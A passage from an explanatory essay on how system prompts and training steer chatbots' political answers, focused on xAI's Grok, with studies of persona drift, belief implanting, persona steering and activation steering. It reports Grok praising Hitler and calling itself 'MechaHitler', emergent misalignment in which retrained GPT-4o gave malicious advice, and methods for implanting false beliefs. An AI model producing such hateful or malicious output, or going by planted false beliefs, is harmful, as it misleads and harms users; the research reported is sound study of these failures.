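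Across 200 conversations, LLaMA 2's obedience to its system prompt fell significantly within eight rounds. The chatbot also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from that copy's replies. The evidence account would predict this, because every cheerful message from the other copy is another example of cheerful conversation.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause of the drift in a smaller LLaMA 2 model. In one attention head, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply each time the other speaker took a turn. Dilution by a growing text would alone have produced a smooth decline. The researchers suspect that this loss of attention contributes to the drift, though they observed only that the two happen together. Boosting attention to the system prompt made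 the model more stable but somewhat reduced its general performance.

More recent work agrees that drift exists but not that it keeps growing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several studies in which compliance fell as conversations got longer, including one where models eventually returned to their default way of responding. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models for 100 turns. Models prompted to be cold became warmer, and those prompted to be sarcastic became less hostile, especially DeepSeek and GPT. The replies moved towards each model's own default rather than becoming erratic, as one would expect if the prompt was losing influence and the prior was not. However, these results on tone may not apply to political leanings, because post-training probably gives models an unusually strong prior for being pleasant.

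In *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of long programming sessions, the drift was instead already there a tenth of the way into a session and then declined slightly. Drift also varied greatly among recent models, with Anthropic's Opus 5 drifting most and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly at all. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) cites evidence that drift settles at a stable level, and describes models that can repeat an instruction correctly while breaking it, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), larger models kept up a persona better than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some of it over a long dialogue.

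Political personas tend to drift in a particular direction. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, then used them as prompts in staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant, prompted only with "You are an American", represented the model's default. Before the debate and after each cycle of replies, every participant rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the ratings out of the conversation so they couldn't influence it.

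The default participant barely moved, and the partisans moved towards it. On three of the four topics the default was close to the Democratic position, so the Republicans moved the most. On illegal immigration it favoured neither side, and both partisans moved towards the middle. Most of the change came in the first cycle. The partisans drifted in the same direction without the default participant, even when two Republicans talked only to each other, which tends to make real partisans more extreme. When the researchers retrained the open model Mistral 7B on Republican answers, participants with the same life stories drifted towards the new default, which is the study's best evidence that the drift came from the weights.

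In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran similar debates with five models, most of them newer, and had a separate model score the statements. They instructed the Republican and the Democrat to win over a neutral participant. The Republican moved towards the Democrat anyway, while the other two stayed roughly where they started. Agreeableness would not explain this, because the Democrat should then have given way too.

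Unlike the earlier study, Bandaru and colleagues found that participants from the same party reinforced each other's views on some topics, so the text of a conversation can sometimes overcome the default. Their scores call for some caution because the judge, Mistral 7B, had leaned left in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, and this may have skewed the scores somewhat.

Drift could well matter on X, where users argue with Grok at length. But the New York Times reporters probably asked each survey question in a fresh conversation. If so, drift can't explain Grok's uneven answers in that test, which must have come from the wording of the lines and from what the model already tended to say.

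### How deep a prompted belief goes

A chatbot's owner may want to change more than its answers to direct questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways to make a model believe false claims. They used 24 claims, from plausible ones about recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective. For training, they generated 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbooks, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

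They first tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks. If it believed that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), it should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, account for it in a bakery's safety rules, and allow for extra wear when estimating the bakery's maintenance budget. Except on the most absurd claims, prompted models applied the claim in their prompt even to tasks only indirectly related to it, as trained models did.

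They then tested whether the models would keep the claim under pressure. In one test, an instruction told the model to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage that contained the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the trained ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. The absurd claims were fragile even after training.

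The first of these pressure tests is a slightly unfair test of prompting. "What you actually believe" is a new instruction that cancels the earlier one, so a model that complies may only show that one prompt can undo another. That is still a serious weakness in practice, because any user can type the same sentence.

Finally, the researchers examined the model's internal activations with probes, small classifiers that estimate whether a model is treating a statement as true. The standard probe generally classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false in both prompted and trained models. A stricter probe could distinguish most of the implanted claims from genuine knowledge, including most of those implanted by training. The case for calling prompted beliefs shallow therefore rests mainly on how models respond when those beliefs are challenged.

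Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found another sign that a system prompt's influence is shallow. They put a false fact in a marked part of the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model's answers agreed with the fact, they almost always mentioned its source. On simple questions, the model used the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. The researchers also translated the model's intermediate activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than when the prompt contained no fact, so the model seems to have represented the claim as untrue.

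The two studies reach different conclusions about what happens inside a prompted model, possibly because Slocum and colleagues used long, persuasive prompts on a much larger model, whereas Sutradhar and Roger supplied a single statement. If so, a company that wants its model to absorb a claim should argue for it at length, but xAI's lines were mostly bare instructions.

To try to remove this weakness, Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in the prompt so that the model would learn to treat the prompt's contents as knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, the model used new false facts as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions. In a version trained on about a thousand facts, the signs of disbelief in its activations had largely disappeared. It still gave way to persistent objections more often than a model trained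 on the particular fact. Prompted beliefs are therefore shallow partly because of how developers train their models. xAI could in principle train Grok to take its prompt more seriously, but that would require changing the weights.

Both studies concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues note that values may behave differently. A model that has dropped a false claim about ovens can return to the true one, but a model that has dropped a view on abortion has no equivalent truth to return to. A prompted value might therefore survive a challenge better. However, most of the models Nogueira and colleagues tested lost their unprompted political opinions in a sustained argument, and it would be surprising if a prompted value survived much better.

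xAI's line about the media is closer to the factual cases, since it asks Grok to assume something about the world. Grok might discount a news report because of it and then, when a user produces the study behind the report, go back to the view in its weights.

### The objection from role-play

The main difficulty for this view is that models are very good at playing characters, so system prompts are not weak in general. A sentence naming Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump was enough to give one model two very different sets of preferences. The models playing Republicans in the debate experiments may have drifted, but they started on the side their prompts assigned. Models prompted with a false baking temperature also used it in code and budgets without further instruction.

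Someone who blames the prompt can accept this and still explain Grok's case. A persona prompt works because it states the positions or names a character whose positions the model already knows. xAI had promised a truth-seeking chatbot, so it could not easily tell Grok to answer everything as a committed conservative. Instead, it wrote lines about sources, courage and independence that did not specify which positions to take.

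A stronger prompt would have made xAI's chatbot lean too far right on some questions. In the illustration above, a prompt worth 3 units would reduce the share of left-leaning answers from 95% to almost half on the first question, but to about 17% on the second and 6% on the third. No single prompt strength balances all three, because the model starts with a different lean on each. A company that wants a caricature can keep adding evidence until every answer changes sides, but one that wants an even-handed chatbot would need a different adjustment for each question.

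## How far a system prompt can move political answers

Most of xAI's prompt lines told Grok how to treat its sources and left the conclusions to the model. Several research groups have instead written political positions directly into the prompt, which changes models' answers a great deal. Their experiments also show that this effect has limits and that measurements of it can easily mislead.

### Twelve personas and seven models

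In May 2026, Bućan and colleagues gave a 70-item political questionnaire to seven commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and three Chinese models, Qwen3.6 Max Preview, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-Chat v3.1. Each item had five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The questionnaire gives scores from 0 to 100 on four axes, and the main results concern two of them. Higher scores mean more left-wing and less pro-market on the economic axis, and more progressive and less traditional on the society axis.

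The researchers wrote 12 persona prompts, covering four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three levels of intensity. Each persona was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that replaced the system prompt and described the model's beliefs. The most extreme left-wing persona treated all wealth as theft, and the most authoritarian one described human nature as "dangerous, sinful, and weak". Each of the seven models completed the 70-question questionnaire ten times with each persona and ten times with none, which gave 63,700 answers.

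The models moved an average of between 24 and 33 points from their baselines across the 12 personas. Grok 4.3 moved 29 points, close to the group average. With the most extreme authoritarian persona, all seven models scored in the authority half of the questionnaire's government axis, which runs from liberty to authority.

A long prompt might move answers merely by being long, so the researchers also tested DeepSeek with a 228-word persona that had no political content, a "reflective inquirer". The model's answers moved 3.94 points, compared with an average of 37.78 for the four most extreme political personas. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the other six models, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the political personas moved answers mostly because of their political content.

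Some of the movement was from a neutral answer to an opinion. Without a persona, the models chose the neutral option 38% of the time on average, and Qwen did so 82% of the time. With the extreme left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%. It is presumably easier to get a model to take a side than to change sides, and Musk mostly complained about sides that Grok had already taken.

### What the percentages measure

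The headline result is that the persona explained about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% of the variance in society scores, while the choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. To get such figures, a researcher measures how far each score lies from the overall average, squares these distances and adds them up. The researcher then does the same with the average score for each persona in place of the individual scores. The persona's share is

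η² = (sum of squares for the persona averages) / (total sum of squares)

and the model's share comes from the averages for each model in the same way.

A small example shows how much these shares depend on the choice of personas. Suppose model A scores 55 on the economic axis and model B scores 65. A left-wing persona raises each score by 30 points and a right-wing persona lowers it by 30, so model A scores 85 and 25, and model B scores 95 and 35. The average of all four scores is 60. The persona averages, 90 and 30, are each 30 points from 60, which adds 30² = 900 to the variance. The model averages, 55 and 65, are each 5 points from 60, which adds 5² = 25. The persona therefore explains 900/925 of the variance, or 97%, and the model explains 3%.

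If the models had still been ten points apart but milder personas had moved each score by only 5 points, the persona and the model would have explained 50% each. With the same ten-point gap and no personas, the model would have explained everything.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they raised the persona's share by choosing personas that would cover the extremes of the map. They argue that this design did not produce the model's low share, because a model that refused to follow the personas would have raised that share. No model refused, which is a real finding. But the shares can't add up to more than 100%, so extreme personas also lower the share left for the model.

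This is why Sakhawat and colleagues could reach a seemingly opposite result. They gave each of their 26 models the same prompt ten times, so answers could differ only because of the model or random variation between runs. The choice of model explained roughly 90% to 96% of the variance in their main analysis. In terms of the example, they measured the gap between A and B without any personas. Both results can be true, because the choice of model matters most until someone steers the model with a persona, which then matters more.

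Neither percentage measures how hard it would be to move a particular model, so the distances in points are more useful to a company like xAI. Differences in how models react to the same persona (the interaction) accounted for about 8% of the variance on the economic axis and 5% on the society axis, several times the share explained by overall differences between models.

The effects of mild prompts were also less consistent between models than those of extreme prompts. The seven models changed their answers on much the same questions when given the most extreme personas. Those changes correlated at 0.66 to 0.81 between models, compared with only 0.34 to 0.46 for the mildest personas. A company that wants a slight correction therefore can't rely much on how another company's model reacted to a similar prompt.

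### Distance moved and distance from the target

Bućan and colleagues measured each persona's effect by displacement and proximity. Displacement is the straight-line distance between a model's baseline and its new position across both main axes. Proximity is the distance between the new position and the end of the axis the persona points toward, so a lower number means the model came closer to that end. The table gives the averages for the most extreme personas.

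| Persona | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

The right-wing persona moved the models much further on economics than the left-wing persona did, but the left-wing persona brought them slightly closer to its target. The models' starting positions explain this. All seven began in the progressive half of the society axis, and all but Grok 4.3 began left of centre on economics. On a scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left), a model that starts at 60 can move only 40 points left but 60 points right. If a left-wing persona takes it to 93 and a right-wing persona takes it to 10, it moves 33 points left and 50 points right, but ends closer to the left-wing target.

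The same lack of room to move further left probably helps explain why Törnberg and Schimmel found a shift eight times as large for Republican askers as for Democrats. An audit that reports only the distance moved can therefore make a left-leaning model seem unusually prone to shift right.

The starting point doesn't explain everything, though. The authoritarian persona moved models further than the libertarian one did and left them closer to its target. The same happened on the government axis, which these two personas address more directly. The average baseline there was about 56, only slightly on the liberty side. The authoritarian persona lowered the average to about 6, a shift of 50 of the 56 points available, while the libertarian persona raised it by 29 of a possible 44. The authoritarian persona therefore moved models through more of the distance available from the baseline, although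 a differently worded libertarian persona might have done better.

### Where personas stop working

Stronger wording eventually stops moving answers further. On the economic axis, five of the seven models, including Grok 4.3, gave less left-wing answers with the most extreme left-wing persona than with the version one step milder. The models hardly ever chose neutral answers by that point, so a shift to neutrality doesn't explain the change. Their training may discourage the most radical positions, or the questionnaire may be unable to record them, since the average score was already within eight points of the end of the scale. The extreme prompt may also have been badly worded. Bućan and colleagues could not separate these causes. This limit hardly matters for Musk, because he promised a neutral chatbot.

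A more relevant limit is that models have more trouble adopting views that seldom go together. In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues gave seven models personas with a position on both main axes, such as left-wing economics with traditional values. All seven came closer to the familiar combinations (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to the unfamiliar ones, by 6 to 13 points. The quadrilateral formed by each model's four average positions covered between 11% (DeepSeek) and 33% (Grok 4.3) of the map.

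In a second follow-up, a persona combined right-wing economics with strong state authority and didn't mention the society axis, but every model still moved into the traditional half of that axis. The questionnaire may explain part of this shift. A single item can count towards several axes, so no set of answers can reach some corners of the map.

Debevc and colleagues found that an authoritarian-left persona usually failed to make models' social answers more authoritarian. They also found a more direct sign that the models themselves group political views together, by having them write an explanation before choosing an option. With this persona, the largest Gemma 3 model rejected "an eye for an eye" in an explanation that favored rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. Its answer followed the left-wing half of the persona, even though the question was about punishment.

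Some commercial models handled the authoritarian left better. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi reached all four combinations of economic and governmental views that Bućan and colleagues requested, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed much closer to their baselines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a capable model, so general ability can't fully explain the difference.

### Two words added to a character

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of left-wing and right-wing steering, used much shorter prompts. The researchers had four small open models answer the Political Compass test as each of 200,000 invented people, using a short description of each person. Most of these characters landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian"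 or "left-libertarian" to every description and ran the test again.

With the right-authoritarian label, Llama 3.1 8B moved 2.2 points to the right and 3.2 points towards authority, on scales that run from −10 to +10. With the left-libertarian label, it also moved slightly to the right and towards authority, though it barely moved on economics. The researchers suggested that bias in the training data might explain the asymmetry. A simpler explanation for small movements is that the model had limited room to move further left, but this can't explain why it moved in the opposite direction.

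In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), the group extended the experiment to seven models, three of them with at least 70 billion weights. These three moved in the direction of each label, but much further to the right than to the left. Qwen2.5-72B moved 5.6 points right and 6.9 points towards authority with the right-authoritarian label, and 1.8 points left and 2.4 points towards liberty with the left-libertarian label. Three of the four smaller models moved right on economics even with the left-libertarian label. Two of them, Mistral and Zephyr, had moved about two points left in the 2024 experiment.

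The later study used cleaned-up versions of the descriptions, and other details of the prompts may have changed, but it is still striking that the same small models reacted to the same label in opposite ways. Perhaps "libertarian" suggests free markets in American usage, and a small model sometimes responds to that association instead of the word "left". Debevc and colleagues found that describing a persona's principles at length moved their larger models further than a short label did, but made no difference to the smallest ones. Detailed descriptions can move Gemma 3 12B across most of the economic scale, from a baseline of −2.7 to −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

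Even with the original descriptions, characters connected with business moved answers to the right, and those connected with history moved them to the left. But most characters stayed in the models' usual quadrant until the researchers added a political label. Because only the label changed, this is unusually clean evidence about what a prompt needs to contain.

### Prompts that ask for neutrality

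A company may not want its chatbot to take a political side. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the free-text answers to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the questions, readers from both parties saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers.

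*Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that telling models to take a neutral stance significantly reduced the left-wing slant that readers perceived, especially among Republicans. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". On the death penalty, a Google model given the instruction made strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Without the instruction, an Alibaba model had called for abolition and had not mentioned victims' families or deterrence.

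The difference in answer format probably explains much of why this result differs from that of Debevc and colleagues, whose centrist prompt made answers milder but hardly changed which side they were on. They used the Political Compass, which has no middle option, so a model told to be neutral can only disagree mildly where it used to disagree strongly, and it still ends up on the same side. In free text, it can present both cases without choosing one. This explanation is an inference, because the two groups also used different models and instructions.

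Readers' perceptions are also easier to change than a questionnaire score. A model could choose the same arguments as before, add careful phrases around them, and look less slanted. Hall himself warns that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or seem slanted and be correct, and he calls neutrality "not a panacea".

Some evidence suggests that answers can satisfy readers on both sides through more than careful phrasing. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 people. On all 20 issues, an answer could win high approval from both camps, even though they disagreed strongly about the issue itself. Politically charged questions were harder to answer this way than neutral ones, which is a problem for a chatbot that replies in the middle of arguments on X.

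The two sets of human ratings differ on Grok. In 2025, readers judged xAI's models the second most left-leaning among those of the eight companies, after OpenAI's. Stray found that default answers leaned liberal for GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, but not for Grok. xAI released new models between the two studies, and the studies used different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to prompting.

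In June 2025, Musk complained about a Grok answer on political violence that he considered false. A plain request to present both sides might have done more to make Grok seem balanced than lines about media bias, but a careful account of both sides would probably not have satisfied him.

### Why xAI's lines did less

Grok 4.3 followed persona prompts about as far as its rivals did, and it reached a wider range of political positions than any of them when a persona combined economic and social views. It is a later model than the ones xAI was struggling with in July 2025, so these results don't prove that the earlier models would have behaved the same way. Still, they make a general resistance to prompts an unlikely explanation for xAI's difficulties.

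A better explanation is that xAI's lines, unlike a persona prompt, never specified which positions to take. The experiments support this. A persona without politics moved DeepSeek about a tenth as far as the political ones did, and most of the invented characters stayed in the models' usual quadrant until they received a political label. None of the experiments compared a persona with a directive about sources, however, so applying this explanation to xAI's lines remains an inference.

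In the New York Times test, Grok's answers had moved right on economics by 11 July and, according to the Times, left on social issues. Persona prompts rarely produce that combination. If Grok had treated the new lines as a request to answer like a conservative, its social answers should have moved right too, as they did in the persona experiments. The comparison is loose, because the Times counted which way answers moved, whereas Bućan and colleagues recorded where they ended up. Still, it suggests that the lines did not work as a weak conservative persona, and that making them more forceful would not necessarily have turned them into a strong one.

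A persona prompt also gives the model a part to play, whereas Grok was supposed to answer as itself, but this difference seems to matter less than one might expect. Törnberg and Schimmel used no system prompt or persona, and their Republican asker wanted "your view", yet the models' answers moved to the right of centre. When the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, the answers moved in the same direction but less far. So a model's stated opinions can shift a long way while it answers as itself, as long as the prompt indicates which answers would fit.

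That cue came from the user, though, so the models may have been adjusting their answers to suit the user. A closer test would keep Grok's name and its description as truth-seeking and add a list of conservative positions for it to hold. The list would probably shift its answers, since the personas that Bućan and colleagues wrote also specified the model's beliefs.

The format of the test may exaggerate the effect of personas. Bućan and colleagues point out that a single label turns a hedged or mixed view into a clear movement in one direction. Debevc and colleagues partly checked this by having models write a free answer and then choose the option that matched it. Where the text stated a clear position, the chosen option agreed with it 95% of the time, so forcing a choice didn't usually create an opinion that wasn't in the text. It may well have hidden qualifications. About 29% of the explanations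 contained qualifying phrases, though the researchers' word list couldn't distinguish real doubt from ordinary caution. Without personas, scores from free answers were within about a point of scores from direct choices, but only 12 prompts per model were similar enough to compare. These results don't measure how much weaker a persona's effect is in ordinary conversation. The Times also used survey questions, so the format is unlikely to explain most of the gap between its results and those of the persona experiments.

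Personas have less effect on tasks that are not questionnaires. Debevc and colleagues had the same models judge whether posts were hate speech. The political roles had moved Political Compass scores by several points, but here they typically changed the estimated probability that a post was hate speech by 2 to 14 percentage points, and they mattered no more than other details of the prompt. An owner who checks only a chatbot's stated opinions could therefore overestimate how thoroughly a persona has changed it.

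The persona experiments also tested the prompt under ideal conditions. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, the persona replaced the whole system prompt, and only an instruction about the answer format followed it. xAI's political instructions were part of a long prompt with many others, and on X the rest of the thread could also influence the answer. These conditions probably weakened the effect of xAI's instructions, but the persona studies didn't vary them, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

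A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle why xAI's 11 July lines did not move Grok's social answers to the right. It would give the same Grok model either those lines or a moderate conservative persona, each with and without the rest of xAI's prompt, and ask the 41 questions from the Times under every version. If the persona moved the social answers to the right while xAI's lines again moved them to the left, the wording of those lines would be the main cause. If the persona left the social answers where they were, the cause would have to lie in the model's weights.

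## Why pushing Grok to the right overshot

xAI did once test Grok's instructions line by line. It did so because on 8 July 2025 Grok went far beyond the conservative answers Musk had wanted and praised Adolf Hitler on X.

The posts began in an argument about floods in Texas that had killed children at a Christian summer camp. According to PolitiFact, a troll account had called the dead children "future fascists", and Grok responded with antisemitic remarks about the account's surname. When a user asked which 20th-century historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it defended the choice when asked why. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped the bot's replies that evening.

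### What xAI's test found

According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored outdated instructions to the software behind the Grok bot on X, where they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to check whether the bad answers stopped.

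xAI blamed three lines in Grok's prompt. One was an instruction to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" for the sake of engagement and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

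The company also described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). An ablation can't establish that. If removing a line stops the behaviour, the line was necessary for the behaviour in this model, but it might have had no effect on another. xAI published no figures, so outsiders don't know whether one line was enough or all three had to be present.

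The log-odds formula from Bigelow and colleagues shows how several lines can each seem responsible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model would praise Hitler in one reply out of 10,000, a log-odds of −9.2. If each of the three lines adds 2 units of evidence and a hostile thread adds 3, the total is −0.2, or a chance of about 45%. Removing any one line lowers the chance to 10%. Keeping all three lines but replacing the hostile thread with a polite question lowers it to 4%. An engineer removing lines one at a time would find that every line mattered a great deal, and a tester who had tried the full prompt on a few polite questions might have seen nothing wrong.

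### The "politically incorrect" line

Many journalists blamed a different sentence that xAI had published a day or two earlier, which permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact, which Poynter owns, that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. He said that encouraging more political incorrectness would bring "a flood of politically incorrect posts".

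The timing makes it unlikely that this line was the whole cause. The line was in the prompt before the outdated instructions returned. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report on its effects, published on the morning of 8 July, describes partisan answers but no praise of Hitler. When the New York Times replayed that prompt, the answers that news outlets quoted were also conservative but not hateful.

xAI treated the line inconsistently. It withdrew the permission from Grok 3 after the posts, yet Grok 4 launched on 9 July with the same permission in its prompt, which surprised Willison. According to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, it was still there after the fixes of 15 July. Accounts of Grok 4's first days describe searches for Musk's opinions and a surname taken from a meme, but not a second run of Nazi posts. This isn't a clean comparison, because Grok 4 was a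 new model and Willison tested it in a private chat, away from the arguments on X. Still, the published line probably moved Grok's answers to the right, and it took something more to produce praise of Hitler.

### Copying hostile users

Musk attributed the rest to users. He called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*, later blamed a fault in the system prompt that let people manipulate it. On this explanation, Grok didn't need to lean towards extremism to praise Hitler, because it had instructions to match the tone of a thread and some people on X set an ugly tone.

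An instruction to match the surrounding text can have a very large effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice and then asked it 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects such as philosophy. When the advice appeared as a log of an assistant's earlier answers, Gemini gave harmful answers 3.9% of the time. A request to continue in the same style raised that to 52.3%. When the advice appeared as reference documents, the same request raised the rate from zero to 68%. Harmless documents did not have this effect, so an instruction to match the tone may do no damage unless the surrounding text has a bad tone.

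Models differ greatly in how much the format of the advice affects them. Presenting it as examples of an assistant's behaviour, instead of as documents, raised Gemini's rate of harmful answers by 30 points and Grok 4.1's by 11, but made no difference for several other models. Grok 4.1 also mostly did not continue harmful text in a tool's output. If the Grok of July 2025 was similar, its own earlier replies in a thread may have influenced it more than posts it had looked up. In that case, one bad reply would have made the next more likely.

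But copying doesn't explain everything Grok wrote. The user who asked about a historical figure hinted at an answer without naming Hitler, and Grok supplied the name itself. Gemini also went beyond copying, since a tip about risky investments doesn't contain a harmful answer to a question about philosophy.

### Traits that come in bundles

A second explanation is that a model learns traits in groups, so a prompt or further training aimed at one trait also changes the others. Sean Goedecke, in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, describes a "personality space". A pretrained model can produce the many characters found in human writing. Post-training narrows the range, and the system prompt narrows it further, to something recognisable as Grok. Developers have little control over which traits lie close together in this space. When they push a model slightly to the right, it also picks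 up whatever the training text associates with the right, and may go "all the way to Mecha-Hitler".

Goedecke says Google made the same mistake in the other direction when it pushed its image generator so hard towards diversity that the generator drew black Nazis in February 2024. He wrote before xAI published its explanation, and he bet that post-training was mainly responsible for Grok's posts because they seemed too extreme for a system prompt to produce. If xAI described its test accurately, the result contradicts his guess. The idea of bundles could still hold, because a prompt could also select a group of traits.

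The journalist Ryan Cooper gives a more political version in The American Prospect. He argues that models are "woke" because post-training teaches them to be kind, truthful and helpful, so training a model to be anti-woke would activate the opposite associations, including cruelty and Nazism. This treats conservative opinions as the opposite of kindness, which the evidence on chatbots doesn't support. In Burn-Murdoch's test, Grok moved people towards the centre-right without any sign of cruelty or Nazism. Goedecke is more careful. He doubts that the closeness of two ideas in human writing carries a moral lesson, and notes that in the 1980s Dungeons & Dragons would have been close to satanic ritual.

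### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence for bundles comes from training experiments. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer about 6,000 programming requests with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got a stronger effect from wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The broader misbehaviour also appeared when the researchers rewarded wrong answers without showing the model any examples of them, which suggests that the model could already behave this way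 before the training.

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, they then broke its activations down into about two million features, each a direction that tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern in text, and found the ones that had become more active. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. The researchers could also undo most of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with little more than a hundred examples of secure code.

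Later work supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these features turned up stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect varies across questions and that a model's activations before the harmful training partly predict where it will appear.

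All of these experiments changed the weights, whereas xAI blamed a prompt. Liu and colleagues largely address this difference, since they produced broad misalignment with text alone. The studies show that bad advice can make a model malicious, but none of them started from ordinary conservative opinions, so they don't show that a preference for lower taxes can have the same effect.

### Political directions inside a model

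Other researchers have looked for bundles in political opinions themselves. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small open models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. They then used the activations of each attention head to predict how liberal or conservative the politician's voting record was. The predictions from the best heads had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Without retraining, the same method also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so it had picked up something more general than politicians' names.

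They then changed the activations while the models wrote short essays:

x′ = x + α σ θ

Here x is a head's normal activation, θ is the direction that distinguishes conservatives from liberals, σ measures how much activations usually vary, and α is the strength of the push. A positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative one more liberal. The same push moved essays on all nine issues in the intended direction, but the correlation between α and the slant of the text was only 0.38 to 0.61, depending on the model.

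This is good evidence that political opinions vary together along a left-right axis, but not that Nazism lies at the end of it. When Kim and colleagues pushed at strengths above 30, the essays became incoherent or thin.

Pushing along the internal axis worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, but Grok's answers on abortion leaned left after xAI's 11 July prompt. If Grok has a similar axis, xAI's lines evidently didn't push it along that axis very consistently.

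*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing the model along this direction could change its policy position, tone and cited authorities together. On a $15 minimum wage, a push to the left produced a favourable study attributed to the Economic Policy Institute, and a push to the right produced an unfavourable one attributed to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Grok's citation of the Heritage Foundation in early July looks rather similar.

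In some of Tam's published examples, the model shifted the opposite way from the push. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, it defended a larger court as constitutional when pushed to the right and gave a warning about democracy when pushed to the left. Removing the direction altogether didn't make the model neutral. It described public health insurance in conservative terms and the repeal of Obamacare in liberal ones. Tam suggests that a single direction may not capture all of a model's partisanship.

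Political opinions may also be easier to separate than these results imply. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models represent different political dimensions separately, and learns a direction in the activations for each. A developer with access to the activations might therefore be able to shift only a model's economic opinions. The trouble that models have with unusual combinations of views suggests that prompts are much less precise.

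### How a prompt selects a character

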